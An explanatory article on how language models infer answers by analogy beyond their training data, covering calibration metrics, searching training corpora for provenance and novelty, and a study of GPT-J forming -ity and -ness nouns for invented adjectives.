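# How language models extrapolate by analogy beyond their training data, and whether they say so

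## What counts as extrapolating by analogy, and what counts as saying so?

A language model extrapolates by analogy when it answers a question about an unfamiliar case by assuming that what is true of similar, familiar cases is true of it too. Chatbot users often see the results, such as a birthplace for a minor author, an option for a command in a little-used programming library, or a plural for a word that someone coined last week. Some of these answers are right and others are made up, but both tend to read like remembered facts. Whether an answer is likely to be correct is a separate question from whether the model recalled or inferred it. The field's usual terms (confidence, uncertainty, calibration) address the first question and don't settle the second.

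### Why a model always has an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives out a probability for every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them in the light of the surrounding text. The list that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. From the last token's hidden state at the top of the stack, the network computes a score s(w) for every token w in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

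p(w | context) = exp(s(w)) / Σᵥ exp(s(v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every exponential is positive and the probabilities add up to one, so the system always has a token to pick, however obscure the question. The system writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and running the network again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how this loop answers questions. After a prompt asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should get a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added to the text, "Darwin" should get one too.

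The loop has no step that detects a missing record. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes invented answers to this, since training always requires the model to guess the next word. Developers then train the model further to make refusals more likely when it lacks the answer. A refusal is also a continuation, so whether the model writes "I don't know" or "Sweden" depends on their probabilities, as with any other strings of words.

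### Two forms of analogy

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden". A model may produce this true sentence because its training text contained the fact. It may also produce exactly the same words because the name sounds Swedish and people with Swedish-sounding names are mostly born in Sweden.

The route through the name is an analogy, and analogies come in two forms. The older psychological experiments used proportions, such as "a is to b as c is to x". *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) gives the example "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ____", which people complete with "fox" because wolves and foxes are related roughly as horses and donkeys are. To solve a proportion, one finds the relation between a and b and applies it to c. One might write the Lindgren case as "Selma Lagerlöf (another Swedish novelist)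 is to Sweden as Astrid Lindgren is to x".

Philosophers usually write analogy as an argument from a source, S, to a target, T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the argument two premises: S is similar to T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q. The conclusion is that T also has Q, or something like Q. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might be inhabited, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does.

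Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, adapt the argument form to language models by writing each fact as a triple of entity, relation and attribute. In their example, they train a model on three triples: a pika has feathers, a finch has feathers, a pika is a bird. They then test whether the model completes "finch, is-a" with "bird". Real pikas are furry relatives of the rabbit, so the conclusion is true even though two of the premises are false. They count how often the attribute carries over from source to target, and state that an analogical inference may be factually wrong. They also treat the proportion as a special case of the argument, one that compares ordered pairs (horse-and-donkey resembles wolf-and-fox).

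Neither form guarantees its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference, and it gives an example of why counting similarities is not enough. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments share their formal properties, but the fact that swans of the same colour flock together gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to cluster. The similarity has to be relevant to the feature being inferred. A Swedish name is relevant to a birthplace because parents mostly choose names current where they live. Sharing initials with Abraham Lincoln gives no reason to think Lindgren was born in Kentucky.

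Models also make inferences that are not analogies of this kind. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Anthropic found signs of both steps inside one of its models. An answer inferred this way is as reliable as the facts it combines, but the Lindgren inference can fail even when everything the model has learned about Swedish names is correct.

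### Outside the training data in what respect?

Extrapolation requires a case that lies outside the model's training distribution, which is the range of text and patterns in text that developers trained it on, together with their frequencies. A new sentence can still fall well inside that range, and most do. Calling an input out-of-distribution means that it is also unlike the training data, and that claim is incomplete until someone specifies how it differs.

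*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, lists the input language, the subject domain and the task as ways a prompt can differ from a language model's training data. An English question about an obscure Estonian chemist is unfamiliar only in its subject. A request for Lindgren's life story in reversed spelling has a familiar subject but an unfamiliar form. The type of difference also affects which failure to expect. According to the survey, when the inputs change, a model may fail to recognise an entity that was not in its training data, such as a medical abbreviation, or may misparse code or XML.

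It is hard to name anything wholly unfamiliar to a model that has read a large part of the public internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and avoids it by using a toy model. The researchers train a model from scratch, one character at a time, on TinyStories, a set of short stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain no spelling mistakes. They then put a single typo into a chosen percentage of the words. Typos are new to this model, and the percentage sets the size of the shift from its training data. The result holds for typos in that small model but does not carry over to a commercial chatbot, which has seen millions of them.

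Extrapolating by analogy is useful when a question resembles the training data enough to suggest an answer, but the data doesn't contain the answer itself. For example, a model trained on thousands of birthplaces and hundreds of Swedish names, but no text about Astrid Lindgren, might extrapolate if asked where she was born.

### Recalled or inferred, right or wrong

Recall here means answering from an association that the training data contained. A recalled answer can be wrong, because training data contain mistakes. An answer can also be inferred even if the fact appeared in the data. For example, a model may not have learned Lindgren's birthplace from a single mention, and may instead infer it from her name. Recalled and inferred answers can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

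| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden", from text about her life | "Astrid Lindgren was born in Stockholm", from a web page with an error (she was born near the town of Vimmerby) |
| Inferred | "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden", from the sound of her name | "Tove Jansson was born in Sweden", from the sound of her name |

Jansson, who created the Moomins, was born in Helsinki, into Finland's Swedish-speaking minority. The inference about her is no worse than the one about Lindgren, but the regularity happens to fail in her case. If the author in the question does not exist, any birthplace is a fabricated answer, though the model may have reached it in the same way.

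"I am not sure" expresses doubt about a claim, while "I am inferring this from similar cases" explains how the speaker reached it. A speaker can say one without the other. Someone who half remembers a biography recalls its details with doubt, while someone who has never met an exception to a pattern infers from it without doubt.

Linguists have long distinguished evidentiality, the grammatical marking of a speaker's evidence, from epistemic modality, the marking of the speaker's degree of confidence. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* maps evidentiality across 418 languages. Of these, 237 have a grammatical marker for indirect evidence, which covers inference and hearsay, and 71 of the 237 also mark direct evidence. In Turkish, for example, *Ahmet geldi* reports that Ahmet came and that the speaker witnessed it, while *Ahmet gelmiş* reports that he came, but not that the speaker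 witnessed it. A few languages have a form for what a speaker assumes from experience with similar situations, which is close to what a language model would need to mark extrapolation by analogy. English has no grammatical evidentials by de Haan's criteria. Its "must", as in "he must have come", also expresses how confident the speaker is. An English sentence can therefore be grammatical without giving the source of its claim, and a model that has learned from English text can leave the source out without writing anything odd.

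### Where a signal can sit

Signalling extrapolation means telling the reader, in any form, that an answer was inferred from similar cases rather than recalled. Researchers looking for any kind of warning check token probability, stated confidence and wording.

Token probability is the probability that the network assigns to each possible next piece of text. It exists for every answer, whether or not anyone asks about confidence, but people using a chat window normally don't see it. It measures how likely text is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. After "Astrid Lindgren was born in", for example, "Sweden" competes with "1907" and "Vimmerby", which are also correct, so "Sweden" can have a modest probability even if the model has learned that she was born there.

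Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model produces this reply the same way it produces all its other text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the reply may therefore reflect a learned style of communication more than the state of the model.

Wording is the confidence or doubt an answer conveys without being asked, through phrases such as "probably" or "I believe". Researchers have to convert these hedges into confidence values to compare them with numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* lists the common ways to do this: people assign a value to each expression, researchers fit a mapping using a small set of examples, or another language model reads the hedge in context and scores it. Every conversion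 loses information because readers interpret hedges differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) finds that people vary substantially in how much doubt they hear in the same hedge, and suggests treating a hedge as a spread of values instead of a single average.

The three can disagree within one model. It may write a flat "Sweden", state 70 per cent when asked, and have assigned the token a probability of 0.4. Evaluations seldom catch this, since, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), they have generally examined hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, often on few models. (Abstention is declining to answer. It would spare the reader the wrong birthplace for Jansson, and it would also withhold the right one for Lindgren.)

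A probability or percentage doesn't show where an answer came from, since a high one may come from a remembered biography or from a strong pattern among names. Words can express both doubt and the source of the answer. "Probably Sweden" expresses only doubt, but "Sweden, judging by her name" gives the source, so a reader who knows about Finland's Swedish speakers can decide how far to trust it.

### Scoring confidence on ten answers

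Most of the evidence about warnings consists of scores for how well confidence matches correctness. Suppose a model names the birthplaces of ten authors. It gives five of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right, so six of the ten are correct overall.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) defines this formally as the requirement that, among all cases that receive the score r, the outcome occurs with probability r. The model that gave the ten answers is overconfident, because only 80 per cent were correct at a confidence of 0.9 and only 40 per cent at 0.6.

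Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the misses into one number. One sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin k, and weights it by the number of answers nₖ in the bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. A perfect score is zero. The result depends on the choice of bins. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) uses ten that hold equal numbers of predictions. Small differences in ECE between two papers therefore mean little.

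The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25. Dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225, where lower is better.

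AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how confidence ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. That gives (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the equivalent construction that gives AUROC its name. As a threshold moves down the confidence scale, the share of right answers above it is plotted against the share of wrong answers above it, and AUROC is the area under the resulting curve. Random confidence gives a diagonal line and an area of 0.5.

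Two variants keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence. In one, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its average accuracy. In the other, it divides each of its original confidence scores by a hundred, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
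| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.009 for five answers, 0.006 for five | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 achieves a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which birthplaces to check, because every pair ties and the ranking is no better than chance. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* makes the general point that a model that outputs the average outcome for every case is calibrated by definition. The Brier score catches the problem because one part of it measures calibration and the other penalises failing to separate good answers from bad. The two parts are 0.025 and 0.20 for the original confidences, and 0 and 0.24 for the constant. Real models can come close to a constant. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites work from 2023 in which models stated an average confidence of 94 per cent whatever the quality of their explanations.

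Dividing confidence scores by a hundred has the opposite effect. The ranking stays the same, but a reader who took 0.009 literally would reject an answer that is right four times in five. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports ECE alongside AUROC to guard against this. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports both for the converse reason, that ECE can look good even when predictions only weakly separate true from false.

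None of these formulas has a term for where an answer came from. For example, a model might give 90 answers, each with a confidence of 0.8. It recalls 60 of them and gets 57 right, and it infers the other 30 from similar cases and gets 15 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, because 72 of the 90 answers (80 per cent) are correct, even though recalled answers are right 95 per cent of the time and inferred ones only 50 per cent. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* describes a stricter standard, which requires calibration within each subgroup as well as overall. That standard would reveal the difference if the subgroups were recalled and inferred answers, but someone would first have to sort the answers into those groups, and the wording of the answers doesn't help with that.

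## How can anyone tell that an output goes beyond the training data?

To tell whether a model recalled an answer or inferred it, someone has to know what text it was trained on. Developers have published the training text of a few models, so anyone can search it. But this text, called a corpus, can run to trillions of tokens, and scanning all of it for each query would take far too long.

### Finding a phrase in trillions of tokens

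*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in a text alphabetically by its suffix, which is everything from that position to the end. The paper's example string "aabaca" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The array stores their starting positions, counting from zero: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4.

Suffixes that begin with the same letters are always next to each other in this list. To count "a", one finds the first and last entries that begin with "a", which span four entries. An entry beginning with "bc" would be between "baca" and "ca", but there is none, so the count is zero. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the remaining entries, and about forty comparisons are enough for a trillion entries.

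The real index does this with tokens, using seven bytes for each one, two for the token and five for its place in the order. Liu and colleagues built it for four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. On one with 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text with an index 44 per cent of the size of the corpus. They used the FM-index, a structure common in genetics, which stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and computes the other entries when needed. It searches raw bytes, so a query can be any string of characters, regardless of token boundaries.

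Researchers searched a corpus of web text for leaked test questions. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted the item as contaminated if at least 80 per cent of the pieces occurred in the corpus. Contamination reached 40 per cent in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and most of the contaminated questions appeared with their correct answers. A model trained on such text could recall answers it was meant to work out.

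### What a count of zero shows

Finding zero matches for a single invented word or name is strong evidence that it is new. Researchers therefore rely on zero counts when they need nonce words (words invented for an experiment) or made-up concepts that could not have been in a model's training data. A zero count is much weaker evidence for longer strings, because most long strings are new.

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens for the wording of ordinary test questions, counting n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). In NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 21 per cent of the 4-grams and 44 per cent of the 5-grams never occurred in the corpus. "Completion of tower of london" had a count of zero, though the corpus surely contains plenty of text about the Tower of London.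 "macos operating system" also had a count of zero, probably more because of Apple's unusual capitalization than because of any gap in coverage.

Human writing departs from existing text almost as quickly. Liu and colleagues took documents they had kept out of their *Infini-gram* corpus and measured, at each token, the longest run of immediately preceding text that also appeared in the corpus. The median length was only six tokens.

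Small edits can stop a tool from matching an output to its source in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces the outputs of OLMo, a family of models with public training data, to the training text by finding long verbatim matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests this tool on code with renamed variables. The tool does well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. Beyond 15 tokens, the new names break the match into short pieces that appear in many documents, and the true source no longer ranks first. The tool scores between 29.7 and 45.3 points lower than the rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

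Another option is to search for the parts of a claim instead of its wording. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that breaks each generated sentence into triples of entity, relation and entity, and counts how often the two entities occur in the same passage or document of the training corpus. If they never do, the system treats the claim as probably false, looks up documents and rewrites the sentence. An inferred claim can still be true, even if its entities never occur together. The paper acknowledges that a count of zero is stronger evidence against a claim than a higher count is for it. Two entities that occur together may be related in some other way. For example, Tove Jansson studied in Stockholm, so the false claim that she was born there would pass.

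### New in wording, old in content

A model might write that Astrid Lindgren "came into the world on a farm outside Vimmerby". Those exact words may appear nowhere in the training data, even though hundreds of biographies state the fact. Searching for the exact words would then make the sentence seem new, although the model could have recalled everything in it.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compare meanings. They use an embedding φ, a function that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The novelty of an output y is its distance from the nearest passage d in the corpus C:

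novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a close paraphrase of a training passage has a novelty near zero.

The researchers estimate whether an output goes beyond the training data in three steps. First, they cut the whole pretraining corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, embed them, and retrieve the 100 chunks closest to the output. This search is fast but coarse. Second, they split the output and the retrieved chunks into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, and a slower model compares these token by token. They keep the highest similarity score for each piece of the output.

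In the third step, the researchers divide each similarity score by the median score of held-out human writing of the same kind and length. They do this because people repeat themselves and each other, so even human text that was never in the corpus scores well above zero, and its score varies with length and subject. A result of 1 means that the output is as close to the training data as new human text would be, and a lower result means that it is more novel.

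They ran this on SmolLM and SmolLM2, small models with public pretraining data, in sizes of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the models continued a human-written document after reading 1,000 tokens of it, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. With no document to continue, both stayed closer to their training data, especially in short outputs. Overall, the models drew on training passages over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had reported, since those studies searched for exact matches and missed paraphrases.

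Novelty also varied by task. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems stayed close to the corpus because there are few ways to write them. Correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were further from it. The larger SmolLM2 models produced less novel outputs than the smaller ones, and models tuned to follow instructions produced more novel outputs than the same models before tuning.

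One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you swallow gum. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 answered that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51. The researchers had kept only answers marked correct, because nonsense is also unlike anything in the corpus and would count as novel. Both gum answers were marked correct, although they contradict each other and the reference answer is that the gum passes through. Some of the tuned models' novelty may therefore come from wrong answers that were marked correct.

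The scores also depend on which human text is used for comparison. When the researchers used a second set of approved TruthfulQA answers, the two tuned SmolLM2 models swapped ranks, though tuned models still scored as more novel than untuned ones. Davydov and colleagues warn against using the scores to identify memorised content or to claim where an output came from. This warning matters for invented facts, because a sentence saying Jansson was born in Stockholm shares nearly all its content with true sentences about her and would probably score as familiar.

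### Does coverage help to catch false answers?

If models extrapolate where they have little training data, measuring how well the data cover a question might show which answers to distrust. Zhang and colleagues tested this with RedPajama-INCITE, a pair of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters whose developers have released the training corpus. The researchers indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of that corpus with a suffix array.

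For each question, the researchers recorded the average corpus count of its n-grams, from one to five tokens long, and the corpus counts of key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. For each answer, they recorded corpus counts for single tokens, token pairs and the whole answer. They also used corpus counts alone to score how predictable each token was from the ones before it. They compared all these measures with the average log-probability that the model assigned to its own answer.

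The tests used three question sets. In TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the model answers factual questions with no text to consult, while in CoQA it gets a passage and has to answer with a short extract from it. Coverage alone was a weak guide. Question counts reached an AUROC of about 0.6 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open and gave no signal for CoQA. The model's own probabilities did better on all three sets. Very common answers were often false, so a high count did not guarantee a correct answer.

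The researchers then trained classifiers to separate true answers from false ones, on samples with equal numbers of each. The table gives the accuracy of a simple cut-off on the answer's probability, and of decision trees that classify each answer with up to three yes-or-no tests. Exact marking counts an answer as true only if it matches a reference answer word for word, while lenient marking accepts partial overlap.

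| Questions, model and marking | Cut-off on probability | Tree, probability only | Tree with raw counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 7B, exact | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA, 7B, exact | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open, 7B, exact | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| NQ-Open, 7B, lenient | 50.9% | 50.1% | 61.0% |
| NQ-Open, 3B, lenient | 58.5% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

On TriviaQA and CoQA, the counts add one or two points. On NQ-Open, the tree with counts beats the plain cut-off by 8.5 points. Its lead over the matching tree without counts is larger, at 14 points, because that tree did worse than the cut-off. These figures are noisy, since the cut-off's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.6 points over five runs. With the 3-billion-parameter model, adding counts makes the tree worse on NQ-Open. With the larger model, no classifier that used the predictability scores instead of raw counts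 beat the cut-off on NQ-Open under exact marking.

Coverage may not account for all of what remains. The fuller trees also received the log-probability of the question, which doesn't come from searching a corpus. In an NQ-Open tree, one branch caught 57 false answers, including some where the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer. One could detect this formatting failure without indexing a trillion tokens.

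### Facts that occur exactly once

A corpus can also be used to estimate how much lies outside it. Suppose a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. By the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 200 in 1,000. A catch with many species that appear only once suggests that many other species haven't been caught yet.

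Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, apply this to facts. They call a fact that occurs once in the training data a monofact, and define the monofact rate for N documents that each state one fact:

μ = (number of facts that occur exactly once) / N

They build on a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. It states that a model's rate of false statements is at least μ minus the model's calibration error and some small correction terms. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts that can't be derived from a rule, such as the year in which *The Shining* came out. It also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, having a Swedish name would not make a person more likely to have been born in Sweden, and a model could almost never be right about something it had not read.

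Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption for part of the unseen territory. They posit a frontier of statements that the data make plausible without settling, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Inferences by analogy would belong here, at least when the similarity is relevant. If a share γ of what a model produces on the frontier is true, then it makes γ / (1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood there. That is one for one when γ is a half, and one for every nine when γ is a tenth. They then bound the probability of a discovery from both sides, up to sampling terms that shrink as the data grow:

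α(1 − ρ)(μ − calibration error) ≤ probability of a discovery ≤ β(μ + calibration error)

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. More monofacts raise both limits.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to name a material's chemical formula from its properties. The training materials came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot, after both models' knowledge cut-offs. The researchers used these dates, instead of a corpus search, as evidence that the models had not seen the test formulas. They varied the share of training examples whose set of chemical elements occurred only once, from none to all, while keeping the total number of examples the same.

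With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the exact formula for 21.3 per cent of test materials when no element set was unique, 22.5 per cent when half were, and 27.8 per cent when all were. A second task, editing DNA sequences to reach a target activity, showed the same upward trend. The trend also held in a run that kept the number of different element sets fixed, so the variety of element sets alone is unlikely to explain the result.

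False formulas also became more common. On unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, discoveries and falsehoods rose together, as the theory predicts. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened most in the sets with many monofacts, and the benefit disappeared.

The experiment is somewhat less exact than the theorem, since a unique set of elements is a kind of material rather than a single fact, and α and β are hard to estimate in any real field. The monofact rate also describes a whole training set, so it roughly indicates how often a model will have to go beyond its data but can't identify the answers in which the model did so.

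### What a search leaves out

All these methods need the training text, which the developers of most leading models do not release. Searching the public web instead can mislead. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of n-grams in a model's output that did not appear in its own training data. This share rose after post-training, the later training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. Earlier work had used a large sample of internet text instead of the training data and found the opposite. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus may explain the disagreement.

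They could search post-training data as well as pretraining data, which is unusual. But they could compare only one pair of models before and after post-training, because so few models have indexed training data. When a search leaves out post-training data, phrases learned from it look original. Davydov and colleagues, who searched only the pretraining corpus, asked a tuned SmolLM2 how many people were in its family. It replied that as an AI it has no personal experiences. That answer scored 0.52, which is much more novel than human text, although the model had probably learned it during tuning.

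Even a complete search of the training data would not show whether a new statement is true. Raising any model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, makes its output more original. In tests by Padmakumar and colleagues on stories, poems and practical problems, the share of unseen n-grams kept rising with temperature, but quality fell past a certain point. Originality at an ordinary temperature doesn't establish quality either. In the poetry task, 57 per cent of the 5-grams from Pythia-12B, an open model, were absent from its training corpus, compared with 51 per cent for lines by human writers. GPT-4o rated the quality of the model's lines at 0.45 out of 1 on average, and that of the human lines at 0.63.

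## Do models form new words by rule or by analogy?

A newly invented word is a good test of extrapolation because a model cannot recall any form of it from its training data. English speakers who hear "that is a wug" know that two of them are "wugs". They may be applying the rule of adding -s to a noun or drawing an analogy with similar words such as "bug" and "bugs", and both methods produce the same plural.

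A rule specifies which words it applies to and how it changes them, and someone who has learned it no longer needs the examples they learned it from. Forming a word by analogy requires going back to remembered words every time. Earlier studies took correct grammar on unseen phrases as evidence that language models had learned rules. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, argue that both accounts predict the same behaviour wherever a language is regular, so they tested an irregular part of English.

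### Two suffixes and 200 invented adjectives

English turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity ("availability") or -ness ("selfishness"). The adjective's ending sometimes makes the choice predictable. In the Pile, a public training corpus, adjectives in -ish form 1,502 different nouns with -ness and none with -ity, while those in -able form 11,081 with -ity and 1,034 with -ness. The choice is less predictable for adjectives in -ive, which form 4,508 nouns with -ity and 2,438 with -ness, and for those in -ous, which form 1,372 with -ity and 2,450 with -ness.

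Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, because its developers trained it on the Pile. They generated 50 made-up adjectives for each of these four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns that could be formed from them occurred in the corpus.

The researchers gave GPT-J each adjective in 12 prompts, which ranged from the bare word with an arrow after it to an instruction to turn the adjective into a noun. GPT-J splits a word like "cormasivity" into several tokens, so they added up the log-probabilities of each noun's tokens and counted the noun with the higher total as the model's choice.

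They also trained two cognitive models on the real adjectives and nouns in the Pile. Both are programs that simulate how people form words, one by rule and the other by analogy. If GPT-J's choices on the nonce words matched one program's more closely than the other's, that would be evidence about how GPT-J generalises.

### How the two programs choose

The rule-based program is the Minimal Generalization Learner, which Albright and Hayes (2003) defended as an account of human speakers in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*. *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy* (Rácz, Beckner and colleagues, 2020) explains its procedure with verbs. The program first treats every pair of forms, such as "ring" and "rang" or "stink" and "stank", as a separate rule. It then merges pairs and keeps the sounds they share, which here gives a rule that changes the vowel before the "ng" sound.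 Adding "swim" and "swam" widens the rule to all nasal consonants.

Each rule gets a score:

raw confidence = hits / scope

The scope is the number of words that fit the rule's description, and the hits are the ones it gives the right form for. "Think" and "blink" fit the vowel rule's description, but their past tenses are "thought" and "blinked". With only these five verbs, the rule would have three hits out of five, a raw confidence of 0.6. The program lowers the score of rules based on few words, then applies the highest-scoring rule that fits the new word.

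The analogical program, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores every word as an exemplar (a remembered instance) and compares the new word i with each stored word j. The distance d(i, j) is the smallest total cost of turning one into the other, where inserting or deleting a sound costs 1 and swapping similar sounds costs less. In the version that Rácz and colleagues use, similarity falls exponentially with distance:

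similarity(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j) / s)

The support for -ness is then the share of all similarity that comes from stored adjectives with a noun in -ness:

support for -ness = Σ similarity to adjectives with -ness / Σ similarity to all stored adjectives

The number s controls how much weight distant words get relative to close ones. Rácz and colleagues set it to 0.9, so one word at a distance of 0.5 counts as much as 16 words at a distance of 3. At 0.4, the value Albright and Hayes used, that one word would count as much as about 500 of them.

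Hofmann and colleagues trained each program in two ways. The type-based version counts each distinct noun (a word type) once, while the token-based version counts every occurrence (a word token), so a noun that occurs 1,000 times in the corpus counts 1,000 times. "Token" here means an occurrence of a word, not one of the pieces of text that a language model processes.

### What happens to "pepulative"

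For the made-up adjective "pepulative", the most reliable rule that fits is to add -ity after -tive, so both versions of the rule learner predict "pepulativity". The type-based exemplar model does too. In the Pile, for example, adjectives ending in -lative form 88 different nouns in -ity and only 27 in -ness.

Several of the closest neighbours, however, have very common nouns in -ness. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times. In the type-based model, "manipulative" counts once for each suffix, so it favours neither. In the token-based model, it strongly favours -ness, and both that model and GPT-J choose "pepulativeness".

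The table shows how often each program's choice matched GPT-J's, averaged over the 12 prompts. Guessing would match half the time.

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For words ending in -able and -ish, all the programs choose the same suffix every time, so these words cannot be used to tell rules from analogy. GPT-J chose -ity after -ish only twice in 600 answers, producing "turgeishity" and "prienishity". The study's preprint, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues' *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), suggests that the earlier parts of the words influenced these two answers, because a transformer (the type of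 network GPT-J is) cannot completely ignore any part of its input.

The token-based exemplar model matches GPT-J best on the two variable endings, -ous and -ive. For -ous, it beats the token-based rule learner by 9 points and the type-based one by 4.6 points (two or three words out of 50), and both differences are statistically significant. For -ive, it beats the token-based rule learner by 2.6 points (about one word), which is not significant.

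Only the combination of analogy and token counts predicts GPT-J's choices well, and it still misses about three in ten. Neither explains the result alone, because the type-based exemplar model has the lowest score for both endings, and token counts make the rule learner worse on -ous.

### Frequency affects regular words too

GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and analogy for the others. Linguists have proposed such dual-mechanism theories for human speakers. In these theories, someone who knows the rule for -ish builds "selfishness" when needed instead of storing it, so how often they have met the word should make no difference.

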